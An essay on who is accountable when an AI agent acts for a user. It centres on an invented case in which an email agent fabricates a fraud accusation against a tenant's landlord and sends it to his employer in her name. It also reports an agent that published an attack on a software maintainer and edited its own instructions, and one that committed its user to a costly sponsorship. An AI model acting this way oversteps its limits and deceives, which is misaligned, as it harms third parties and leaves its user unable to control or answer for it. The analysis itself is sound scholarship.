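# Artificial Moral Agents and Who Is Accountable When an AI Acts for a User

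## What it means for an AI to act for a user, and what there is to judge

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions along the way, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. The user delegates a task to the agent, along with the authority to carry it out. The agent then works out the steps, and sometimes one of them harms somebody. The user may not have chosen that step or known about it, and nobody can sue the agent because it has no money or legal standing. Philosophers, lawyers and the companies that sell such agents disagree about who is accountable for the harm.

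Some writers start with the agent and ask whether it could be an artificial moral agent, meaning an artificial system that weighs moral considerations in deciding what to do, and whether anyone could sensibly blame it. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum has given one account of such agents. Others start with the user. They hold that an AI agent has only derived agency, meaning that it can act because a person set its goal and gave it permissions. They conclude that this person should answer for how the agent uses the power she gave it.

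### The tenant's deposit

In an invented case, a tenant moved out of her flat two months ago, and her landlord has not returned the deposit. She subscribes to an AI assistant and types: "My landlord still hasn't returned my deposit. Please get it back for me." She connects her email account and lets the assistant read and send mail. When the set-up screen asks whether she wants to approve each message or let the assistant send them by itself, she chooses the second option because she doesn't want to deal with the matter herself. She does not say whom the assistant may write to.

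The agent reads the lease and the old correspondence and sends the landlord two polite reminders, which he does not answer. The agent then searches the web for his name, finds that he works in the accounts department of a building firm, and emails the firm's personnel office. It sends the email from the tenant's address, signed with her name, and accuses the landlord of defrauding several tenants with forged repair bills. The model made up this accusation, and nothing in her inbox supports it. The firm suspends the landlord while it investigates, and the tenant learns of the accusation the next morning from the firm's reply.

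The landlord suffers most. Whatever his reasons for keeping the deposit, he forged nothing, and he may lose his job. The firm loses time. The tenant is worse off too, because a false accusation has been made in her name and she is no closer to getting her deposit back. The deployer, the company that offers the assistant as a service, wrote its standing instructions, including one to keep following up until a matter is settled. The developer, a separate company, built the model the assistant runs on.

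Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

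An episode from February 2026 is closer to the tenant's case. An agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, which the maintainer describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent's operator, who is still anonymous, claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

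### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text and by itself can only produce text. The software around it supplies tools, such as a web search or a function that sends an email. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Permissions determine which tools the model may use, on whose accounts, and whether a person must approve first. In the tenant's case, the cycle repeated many times between her short request and the email to the firm, and she saw none of it.

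The tenant's assistant meets all four criteria for an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 widely used products. An agent must make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. It must plan how to reach a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things in the world rather than only chat, and it must handle vague instructions across different tasks.

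The model receives instructions from several parties. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts. In the paper's description, the model's provider shapes an agent through training and built-in constraints, and the agent's owner shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. The owner in that study both configures and uses the agent. The tenant has a much smaller part, because the deployer did most of the configuring before she arrived. Such a split is common. Nearly all the products in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, often under another company's brand.

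The index also helps explain how the email could have gone out unnoticed. At the end of 2025, the browser agents that asked for the user's approval did so only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, and an email to somebody's employer is neither. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. The personnel office would have had little reason to doubt that the tenant had written the email herself.

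The word "agent" is one source of confusion. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, find two uses of it in the literature. In engineering, an agent is anything that pursues a goal with some independence. Singapore's government framework of January 2026 uses the word this way and refers to steps towards "a user-defined goal". In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind her. The tenant's assistant is clearly an agent in the engineering sense. A judge has to decide, among other things, whether it was also her agent in the legal sense when it wrote to the firm.

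### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomous" is a bigger problem, because the argument about responsibility can depend on what it means. In computer science, a system is autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for a long time without step-by-step control. Staufer and colleagues use the word only in this sense, and grade products from level 1, where the user directs and decides, to level 5, where the user only observes. They place browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. People thus grant this kind of autonomy to a system, and the tenant granted more of it when she chose not to approve each message.

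In the philosophical sense, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, 2012). She sets her own goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now humans specify most of the goals of AI agents, while the agents can choose sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless taxi works out how to get there. Humans, by contrast, also form and revise their final goals.

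By this measure the tenant's agent had a good deal of engineering autonomy and little or none of the philosophical kind. It found the employer by itself, but it did so to recover the deposit she wanted back. The distinction is less clear for the agent that attacked the maintainer. That agent ran on a plain-text file describing its personality, which it had permission to rewrite, and its operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the file. An agent that edits its own standing instructions is doing more than choosing how to reach someone else's goal, though it is still far from leading a life of its own.

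### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, whether or not it is to blame. A storm, for example, can be causally responsible for a fallen tree. Someone is morally responsible if they are a fitting target of praise or blame, which ordinarily requires a voluntary act. Someone is accountable if they must explain the outcome to others and bear the consequences. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, focuses on the people affected by a decision, who may demand reasons for it and to whom somebody owes an answer. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it may exist without blame. An employer can be liable for harm an employee does on the job, no matter how careful the employer was.

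In the tenant's case, causation, blame, accountability and liability fall on different parties. The agent composed and sent the email, but the tenant's request, the deployer's instruction to keep following up, the developer's training and the landlord's silence all contributed to it. Blame may fall on fewer of them. If the deployer had already received complaints about invented accusations and changed nothing, most people would blame it more than a tenant who wanted only her own money. The tenant is still the first person anyone calls to account, because the firm has her name and address. But she cannot explain much, since the record of what the agent did is probably on the deployer's servers. A court might order the tenant or one of the companies to pay, even without finding anyone at fault.

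Responsibility can be backward-looking, about who was at fault for what happened, or forward-looking, about who must now repair the damage and prevent a repetition. A person can have one without the other. The tenant may not be at fault for the accusation and still have to retract it this morning, because a retraction from anyone else would carry less weight with the firm. Only the companies can change the product so that it stops before writing to a stranger's employer. In the maintainer's case, even if the attack came as a complete surprise to the operator, that does not excuse leaving the agent running for six days afterwards.

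Moral responsibility traditionally has two conditions, which Coeckelbergh traces to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the act originate in the person and that she have a sufficient degree of control over it. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing, or at least was in a position to know what might come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to act as a further condition, while Coeckelbergh treats it as part of control. The tenant partly meets each condition. She controlled the task and the access, but not the message. She also knew that emails would go out in her name, though she didn't know what this one would allege. If the same is true of everyone else involved, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it.

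### The thesis

The claim to test is that the AI's agency comes from the user, who therefore remains accountable for what it does. One can accept the premise about agency without accepting the conclusion about accountability.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who may visit a website should be able to send an agent in her place, because she delegates her own authority to the agent and its visit is an exercise of her autonomy. This argument holds only while the agent stays within the scope she authorised and within the limits that would bind her too. The tenant authorised her agent to send emails, but not to make a false accusation of fraud, which she had no right to make herself. The premise that ties the agent's acts to the user may therefore release her from accountability when the agent begins to cause harm.

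The conclusion already appears in contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever the company's services do on her behalf, and warn her that these may not "operate as you intended". Such a clause can settle responsibility between the user and the company, as far as the law allows. But the landlord signed nothing, so the clause alone does not determine whom he should pursue.

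*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise assigns ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner. But it also states the principle that agents capable of autonomous decisions are responsible for their own choices, while users fully determine the agents that are not. This principle clears the tenant of responsibility if "autonomous" is meant in the engineers' sense, since her agent made its decisions without her, but not if it is meant in the philosophers' sense.

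Coeckelbergh's position is close to the thesis but weaker. He assumes without argument that AI systems lack the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires, and concludes that the humans who develop and use the technology remain responsible for delegated decisions. This establishes only that some human is responsible. It would take a further argument to show that the user is responsible and that the deployer and developer are not. "Accountability stays with the user" could mean that the user is accountable along with others or that she alone is, and the first claim is much easier to defend.

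There is also a practical worry. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that nobody can sue the AI, and that its owner may escape liability by arguing that she neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. If that argument succeeds and no one else takes responsibility, the landlord has no one to complain to about the ruined reputation.

### The order of questions

A judge would first establish the facts from the log, which records what the user asked for and what the agent did. Yao proposes using it to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by affecting third parties or having legal consequences? In the tenant's case, the answer to all four is arguably yes.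 Pressuring the landlord was a means of getting the deposit, the agent had permission to send email, and nobody confirmed an accusation that could get a man fired.

Without a full log, it remains uncertain what happened. The maintainer, who had only the agent's public activity and the operator's account as evidence, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI.

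With the facts in hand, the questions come in this order:

1. Can the agent answer for the accusation itself, or must a person or company do so?
2. Whose agency did it exercise when it wrote to the firm?
3. What did the tenant control, and what could she have foreseen?
4. How should responsibility divide among her, the deployer and the developer?
5. Does delegating to a machine change how users behave, or distort how other people blame them?
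6. What have courts and legislatures decided about such cases?
7. How could the tenant and the two companies have arranged the delegation so that, when the landlord asked for an explanation, someone was able to give it?

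## Dignum's account of artificial moral agents

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden, has worked on AI since the 1980s. She set out her account of artificial moral agents (AMAs) in *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017), a paper for engineers that she wrote while at Delft University of Technology. The paper begins with choices a machine might face when no human is there to decide. A medicine dispenser may hold too little of a drug for two patients. A care robot may have to choose between what a patient wants and what is best for his health. Dignum mainly asks how designers can prepare a machine for such choices. She discusses who is accountable for the results more briefly and less consistently.

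### Three levels of moral ability

Dignum takes a three-level scale from *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A system moves up the scale as it gains social awareness and autonomy in the engineers' sense.

Tools, such as search engines, are at the bottom. They have neither autonomy nor social awareness, and Dignum does not count them as ethical systems. They still embody the values of the engineers who designed them, and this is their "operational morality". For instance, a search engine might hide certain results from children because its engineers thought it should.

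Assistants, the next category, act independently in open environments. They have "functional morality", meaning they respond to ethically relevant features of a situation by following rules someone built into them. An assistant can adjust its actions to human norms, but it does not question the rules.

AMAs, which Dignum also calls partners, are at the top. An AMA can reflect on its own behaviour, argue about it, and adjust it to the people it works with. It evaluates the moral and social consequences of a decision and uses that evaluation to decide. It can also explain its actions in moral terms, which for Dignum means showing how its beliefs led to its decision. Her definition is stricter than the one used in this report, which only requires an AMA to weigh moral considerations.

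An AMA needs an ethical theory to reason with, and different theories lead to different actions. Dignum illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A system that considers only consequences diverts the trolley, while one built on human rights does not, because on that view nobody may decide whether another person lives or dies. The theories also require different programming. An action's consequences can extend indefinitely in time and space, so the designers of the first system must decide how far it should trace them. A duty-based system must be able to relate each possible action to the norms in force.

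In the tenant's case, either kind of system could have stopped the email. The first kind would have weighed the deposit against a man's job, and the second would have checked the email against a rule forbidding unfounded accusations.

Somebody must also decide which values come first. Dignum gives the example of a self-driving car, which will tend to protect its passenger if it prioritizes pleasure, and pedestrians if it prioritizes benevolence. She suggests that designers could ask the community, but warns that what people accept is not always morally acceptable. People therefore supply the priorities an AMA's moral reasoning starts from, as well as the goal it works toward.

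### Four ways to make a decision

A machine facing a moral choice does not have to make the choice itself. Dignum describes four arrangements.

Under human control, a person or group decides. With an autopilot, the system flies and the pilot supervises. With what Dignum calls a "guardian angel", the system supervises the human. For both autopilots and guardian angels, the designers must make sure that the person knows enough about the situation when she has to step in.

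Regulation means arranging the environment so that the dilemma never comes up. On a smart highway, for example, the road infrastructure controls the cars so that they cannot deviate. Someone still has to do the moral thinking, but the highway's designers can do it in advance.

In the third arrangement, the AMA decides by its own moral reasoning. This is the most demanding for the machine, which must reason in real time and be able to explain its decisions afterwards.

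The last option is for the system to pick at random when both available actions are wrong, so that nobody deliberately chooses between them. The medicine dispenser could draw lots between the two patients. Dignum compares this with how people decide under time pressure, when they tend to rely on justice and fairness instead of careful reasoning. The comparison is strained because someone who quickly judges what is fair is not choosing at random.

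Dignum matches these arrangements to the levels. Tools need human control, assistants need only limited moral reasoning if their environment is regulated, and only artificial moral agents should rely on their own reasoning. Any system can choose at random.

### Where the tenant's agent falls

On Dignum's scale, the tenant's agent is an assistant. It is more than a tool because it chose its own steps in an open environment and followed some norms of ordinary correspondence by keeping its first two reminders polite. Whatever morality it had came from the developer's training and the deployer's instructions. Training is not quite what Dignum meant by hard-wired rules, because nobody wrote the resulting rules down one by one, but it serves the same purpose.

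An AMA must evaluate its own decision and let the evaluation affect what it does, so it is not enough that the model behind the agent can discuss ethics fluently. The model would probably have given a sensible answer if the tenant had asked whether people should accuse others of fraud without evidence. But nothing in the case suggests that the agent weighed the harm to the landlord before it wrote to his employer. Even if the log contained such reasoning, someone would have to find out whether it had influenced the decision. An agent that stopped before writing to the employer and told the tenant that it had no evidence of fraud would have come closer to the third level.

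The agent also lacked the safeguards that Dignum's scheme requires for an assistant. Its email account did not constrain it as a smart highway would, since it could write to anyone whose address it could find. There was no human control either, because the tenant had chosen not to approve messages. The agent was therefore making a kind of decision that Dignum reserves for AMAs, with only an assistant's moral ability. An approval screen would have met Dignum's standard for human control only if it had also shown the tenant that the accusation had no source. Otherwise the tenant might have assumed that the agent had found evidence on the web.

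### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum proposes three principles for designing AI systems. They extend the older principles of autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, which she takes partly from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

- Accountability: it must be possible to derive the decision from the algorithms and data that the system used. The system therefore needs some representation of the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates.
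- Responsibility: a clear chain must link the decision to the user, the owner, the manufacturer, the developer and everyone else whose actions contributed to it.
- Transparency: people must be able to inspect the algorithms, and to find out what data the system used and where the data came from.

Later in the paper, she redefines accountability and responsibility. Accountability now concerns answerability, blameworthiness and liability, while responsibility means being in charge or being the cause of a success or failure. She concludes that a machine-learning system can be "not accountable but responsible", because it cannot explain its decision or answer for it, but people can point to it as the cause. She contrasts this with company heads who claimed to be accountable for business decisions but not responsible for fraud, and cites an interview with Kenneth Lay, the former head of Enron.

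In this report's terms, such a machine is causally responsible, as the tenant's agent was for the accusation. That agent was also, in a loose sense, in charge of the correspondence, but neither fact makes it appropriate to blame the agent. A reader who sees Dignum's phrase without her definition could easily take it to mean the opposite, that the machine is at fault and only the formalities are missing.

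Her definitions also cause a problem for her claim that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a system decides by chance. If a dispenser draws lots and gives the drug to one patient, it has still caused the other to go without. The claim is true only if "responsible" means being in charge, not being the cause. It also leaves out the people who decided that the dispenser should draw lots, who can be asked to explain that decision.

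A summary table in Dignum's paper shows who is accountable and responsible under three of the arrangements. Under human control, both accountability and responsibility pass to the user. Under regulation, they lie with institutions. For an AMA, Dignum assigns both to the system itself, which is accountable "by explanation" and responsible "by deliberation". This seems to contradict the phrase "not accountable but responsible", unless the phrase applies only to systems that cannot explain themselves, which by her definition are not AMAs. Her definition of accountability also covers blameworthiness and liability, and it is harder to see how an explanation could make a machine blameworthy or liable.

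The chain of responsibility is the part of Dignum's account most relevant to the tenant's case. It includes the user, owner, manufacturer and developer, and Dignum adds that societal, legal and physical infrastructure also helps to determine a decision. Here, the developer of the model and the deployer of the assistant both belong in the chain. The paper's conclusion is less clear. Dignum writes that AI systems, being artefacts, are fully under the control and responsibility of "their owners or users", but in a subscription service these are different parties, and the tenant uses the assistant without owning any part of it. Dignum then says that learning systems can act in ways that people cannot always direct or predict, which is hard to reconcile with full control.

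### Her later position

Dignum changed her definitions within months. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2017) defines "accountability" as the need to explain and justify decisions to users and others, dropping blame and liability from the definition. "Responsibility" now refers both to the role of people and to an AI system's ability to answer for its decision and identify errors. She asks, without answering, who would be to blame if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. Her candidates include the builders of the hardware and software, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its decision-making settings, and the car itself, because its behaviour is based on its own learning.

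Two years later, in a book with the same main title, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2019) argues that an AI system is an artefact, a tool that people built for a purpose, and that responsibility therefore "can never lie with the AI system". She rejects proposals to make AI systems legal persons because they act on behalf of people or companies, whose existing legal personhood she considers enough to deal with the legal issues. A review by Yorke-Smith (2020) quotes a later passage in which she writes that no artefact, however advanced, should be called "autonomous" in the original philosophical sense. She concludes that an artefact can never have the same moral standing as a human being.

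Dignum writes much less about which human is responsible. She asks who should answer for a parole decision or a refused mortgage when an AI system was involved, and lists the developer of the algorithm, the providers of the data, the makers of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the use, and the user who accepted the machine's decision. She admits that distributing responsibility correctly among them is "no simple matter". Yorke-Smith finds the book short on practical detail and wishes it had included case studies. With a case like the tenant's, Dignum would have had to say how much of the blame, if any, belongs to someone who never saw a particular decision and so never accepted one.

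Three years later, in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) denies that making AI ethical hands responsibility to machines and so releases people from it. In her view, people and organisations become responsible both for what the system does and for their decision to use AI in that situation. Although the tenant did not decide to accuse anyone of fraud, she did decide to let software handle a dispute with another person without supervision.

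In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and her Umeå colleague Frank Dignum (2025) turn to agents built on language models and compare them with the agents researchers had designed over the previous three decades. They object that the autonomy of the newer systems is "largely behavioral rather than reasoned". A language-model agent may behave as if it had a goal and a plan, but it has no separate record of the goal, so nobody can check whether a given action serves that goal.

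Many older agents used an architecture called belief–desire–intention, which keeps separate records of the agent's beliefs, its goals, and which of those goals it has committed to pursuing. Because its goals are explicit, the agent can work out whether a plan still makes sense and when to give up. An agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris, for example, can stop once it has tried all the reasonable routes, instead of booking a trip via Rome. If it cannot find a suitable action, it asks the user. Dignum and Dignum think a bad action is often worse than none, because other agents may act on it before the user notices.

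Two of their examples resemble the tenant's case. In one, an agent has to make an appointment with a person who is unavailable, and books one with somebody else instead of trying another day. In the other, a user wants to avoid a visitor, so his agent asks the host's agent whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent doesn't know, so it asks the visitor, and gives the user's request as its reason. In each example an agent contacts someone the user never meant to involve, as the tenant's agent did when the landlord didn't reply.

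Explicit goals would not be enough to prevent this, because writing to the employer did serve the goal of recovering the deposit. Dignum and Dignum also want agents to have roles and norms. A manager may ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the manager's home, because that is outside the secretary's role. They argue that a personal assistant should likewise understand when to obey an order and when to question it. Its norms should not be absolute, because people accept that a man may break the speed limit when his partner is about to give birth.

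Once the only ways left to follow up would hurt someone, the agent should have questioned the deployer's standing instruction to keep following up until a matter was settled, though it had no reason to question the tenant's own proper request for her deposit. It should also have questioned its own plan. An agent with an explicit role, such as corresponding with the landlord about the deposit, could have recognised that contacting the firm's personnel office was outside that role.

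Dignum and Dignum concede that explicit rules require someone to enter the knowledge by hand, and that the agent may be unable to handle a situation nobody foresaw. They therefore suggest combining the two designs, so that a traditional agent tracks the goal and checks the results while a language model works out the practical details. They argue from examples and report no experiment with such a combination, so we can only guess how well it would have restrained the tenant's agent. They also observe that few governance frameworks specify who is responsible for what an agent does, but they do not specify it themselves.

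Dignum's 2026 statements return to human choice. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), which announces *The AI Paradox*, reports her view that AI is a human-made system and that it is a mistake to see it as "autonomous magic". In a July interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that AI is not like the weather, because people build it and could build it differently or not at all. She added that, in most cases, a very small group makes those decisions. This emphasizes developers more than people like the tenant, although Dignum also wants users to ask why they are using AI. She did not discuss what happens when a user delegates a task to an agent.

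### Whether the positions fit together

If engineers built a full AMA in the 2017 sense, whether all accountability could still rest with people would depend on what accountability includes. Here it means explaining an outcome to others and bearing the consequences. An AMA can by definition explain its decisions. But Dignum's definition doesn't require it to have money, legal standing or the capacity to be punished, so the definition gives no reason to think it could bear consequences.

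The positions are therefore compatible if an AMA is accountable only in the narrow sense used in Dignum's article for the telecommunication union, where accountability means explaining and justifying. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines how software could take part in such exchanges. If the landlord demanded to know why he had lost his job, an AMA could give him its reasons, but a person or company would still have to confirm that those were the real reasons, apologise, and pay. On this reading, the word "accountable" in the 2017 table is too strong, and so is the name "artificial moral agent" if a moral agent is someone others can blame. Dignum describes a machine that reasons about morality on behalf of people who remain answerable for it.

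Her argument that no artefact could be more than this is weaker. It is based on a thing's origin, whereas her definition of an AMA is about what a thing can do. Someone who thinks that having the right abilities makes something a moral agent will not be persuaded otherwise by the fact that engineers built it. The remark about philosophical autonomy may supply the missing step. If an artefact only pursues purposes that others gave it, one could argue that its conduct is never fully its own. That argument fits the tenant's agent better than the one that attacked the software maintainer, which could edit its own standing instructions.

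Excluding the machine also does not settle how much the user must answer for. In 2017 Dignum based the responsibility of owners and users on their control over the system, but then described systems they cannot fully control. The decision to use AI, which she added in 2022, is a firmer basis because the tenant did control that decision. But answering for it is separate from answering for the accusation of fraud, and deciding to use AI is a much smaller decision than accusing a man of fraud. The deployer made a similar decision for all its customers when it offered to send messages without approval.

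## Judging whether the AI itself can be held to account

If abilities matter more than origins, we need to know which abilities would make a machine accountable. Philosophers have proposed several tests and disagree about systems like the tenant's agent. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) gives two usual reasons for denying that robots can be morally responsible: they lack features such as consciousness, empathy and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things), and holding them accountable seems senseless. The first reason can hold without the second, since a machine without a mind might still respond usefully to correction.

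### Accountability without a mind

The most permissive test comes from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They consider only what an observer can see a system do, and the observer must first choose a "level of abstraction", the set of features to look at. An owner might describe a car by its garage and history, a mechanic by its engine, and an insurer by its running costs, and each description would be correct at its own level.

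At the chosen level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate the role of levels with Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random. If Menace loses, he removes the beads it played, and if it draws or wins, he adds more of them. After enough games it never loses. Someone who watches a series of games sees Menace change how it plays, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads finds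 a fixed procedure for updating the boxes, so at that level Menace does not adapt and is not an agent.

The result for the tenant's agent also depends on the level of abstraction. The tenant saw an agent that exchanged messages with the landlord, ran a web search nobody had asked for, and changed tactics when politeness failed. An engineer at the developer would see a neural network whose numerical settings, called weights, stayed the same. Only the text it processed changed, growing longer and longer. Floridi and Sanders think a level that hides the code is appropriate when users cannot inspect the code. That is reasonable for the tenant, but the developer can inspect its own model and should not be able to present a defect in it as somebody else's conduct.

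On this account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To judge it, people choose a function that turns the observed behaviour into a number, and a tolerance that the number must not exceed. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. For the tenant's assistant, it could be the number of accusations it sends without a supporting document, with a tolerance of zero. The email to the firm would then make the agent "morally evil". But people choose both the function and the tolerance, so the moral judgment remains theirs.

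Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it was the source of it and the outcome was morally good or bad. To be responsible, it would also need the right intentions, and they concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. Their human example is Oedipus, who was the source of evil but not to blame for it, since he killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing so. Accountability in this sense is close to causal responsibility, except that the cause must be an agent and the effect must matter morally. It means much less than having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences.

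The penalties are correspondingly modest. People can monitor and modify the offending agent, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. In the tenant's case, the deployer could rewrite the instruction to keep following up, cut off the agent's access to email, or delete the assistant. These are sensible precautions, but people have to carry them out, and they don't help the landlord.

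Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, object that such measures are just take-downs, like those of a cybersecurity system. They see no more reason to call this attributing responsibility than to say that swatting a fly attributes responsibility to the fly. Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this, since they compare re-engineering an agent to raising a river's banks after a flood.

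The two sides disagree more seriously about what happens once people have identified a machine as the source. Floridi and Sanders think people can then "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual". Schmitz and Bryson warn of "ethics sinks", responsibility gaps that go unnoticed because people have mistaken something for a moral agent. In the landlord's case, if the tenant, the firm and the deployer all agreed that the agent was at fault, and the deployer deleted it, they might consider the matter closed while the landlord was still suspended.

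Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the same levels of abstraction to ask whether a designer remains responsible for an agent that rewrites its own program. They conclude that the designer does, because the limits the designer sets strongly influence how the agent changes. For example, the agent that attacked the software maintainer could edit its personality file only because somebody had given it permission.

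### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into four kinds, which Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, explains with examples.

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects that nobody need have built into it as such. A digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has values built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too close to the ground. A slot machine designed to keep people playing has vices built in.
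- An explicit ethical agent recognises morally relevant information, processes it and reaches a decision, much as a chess program represents the board and works out a move.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. So far, only humans are known to have all three.

Dignum's highest level corresponds roughly to Moor's explicit agent, so Moor's scale goes one step further. Misselhorn doubts that Moor's first two kinds are agents at all, because the moral quality of a watch depends on how it is used, and the moral quality of a cockpit alarm depends on its designers.

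The tenant's agent is certainly an ethical impact agent, since a man may have lost his job because of it. It is also an implicit ethical agent, because the developer trained it to write courteously. It is probably not an explicit one. An explicit agent would have to keep track of the morally relevant facts, as a chess program keeps track of the pieces, and nothing in the case suggests that this agent kept track of whether its accusation was true.

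Even an explicit ethical agent would not necessarily deserve blame. Moor recommended that engineers aim for explicit agents because these seemed technically realistic, while it was unclear whether a machine could ever have consciousness or free will. If blame requires those properties, an explicit agent cannot be blamed for its failures, even though it is a safer product.

### Whether a moral agent needs a mind

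Johnson (2006), in *Computer Systems*, argues that blame requires a mind. On the traditional account of moral agency, a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions give her a reason to act and cause her body to move. Johnson finds that computers meet four of this account's five conditions but fail the other because they have no mental states. Even if some of their internal states were called mental, these would not include "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

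Johnson considers computers moral entities, though not moral agents. People create computers, unlike rocks, for a purpose that shapes what the machines do, so she does not see them as morally neutral. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson wants people to evaluate all three. She and Thomas Powers also compared computers to surrogate agents, such as lawyers, who act for a client within a role. On her view, the agent's part in the email is worth examining because this leads back to the people who built and used the agent.

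The usual reply is that nobody can observe another person's mental states either. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes a proposal by Johansson to treat a machine as if it had beliefs and desires whenever it shows the signs that people rely on in one another. This reply has become weaker with language models, which learn from human writing to produce the sentences people use to express regret or good intentions. A moving apology from the tenant's agent would give the landlord little evidence of regret, because the training could produce the same words without it.

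Johnson also argues that computers remain products of human decisions, however independently they behave. Behdadi and Munthe answer that this argument would rule out people as moral agents too, because parents supply a child's genes and much of her upbringing. They are right that having makers doesn't by itself disqualify an agent. But a developer has more power over a model than parents have over a child, and that power continues. The developer can later retrain the model to suit a different product, which parents cannot do with an adult child.

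Freedom raises a similar difficulty. Floridi and Sanders require only that the agent is not deterministic and could have acted differently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tenant's request could have led to a harmless third reminder instead. But randomness does not make the outcome the agent's own choice. Johnson places human freedom in a "mysterious" non-deterministic side of human behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe object that this leaves her account open to the standard doubts about whether humans have free will.

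Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that to be a moral agent is to be accountable for one's behaviour under moral standards. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires an agent to understand moral concepts, grasp basic principles, identify the facts that make a rule relevant, and apply the rule correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of this presupposes consciousness. He adds that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

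The tenant's agent failed to recognise that an email about a deposit had become a false accusation, whatever it could have said about such accusations in general. This is a failure of moral knowledge in Himma's sense, whether or not the agent was conscious. But a single failure does not prove that an agent lacks the capacity for moral knowledge, since people who know right from wrong also do wrong.

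Consciousness is harder to judge. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Himma allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious, so his argument doesn't exclude machines permanently. But until someone can show that an agent is conscious, his argument gives the landlord no reason to think the agent can fittingly be blamed.

### What accountability is for

Schmitz and Bryson think the debate pays too much attention to consciousness, which has no agreed measure. They think the purpose of accountability is to maintain and improve a society. It does this by rewarding some conduct and punishing other conduct, so it needs participants whom a penalty can deter. Humans have deep and lasting aversions to losing their liberty, status or health, and they can understand and negotiate rules. Other social animals share these aversions, and some AI systems may share the ability to understand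 text, but only adult humans have both.

A developer can easily make an AI system respond to incentives or stop responding to them. Schmitz and Bryson argue that the threat of deletion need not make an AI behave well, because a program need not have any concept of deletion or any internal quantity that rises with the danger. If a developer did install a fear of deletion, the developer, an operator or a capable intruder could remove it. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that people should hold only humans to account.

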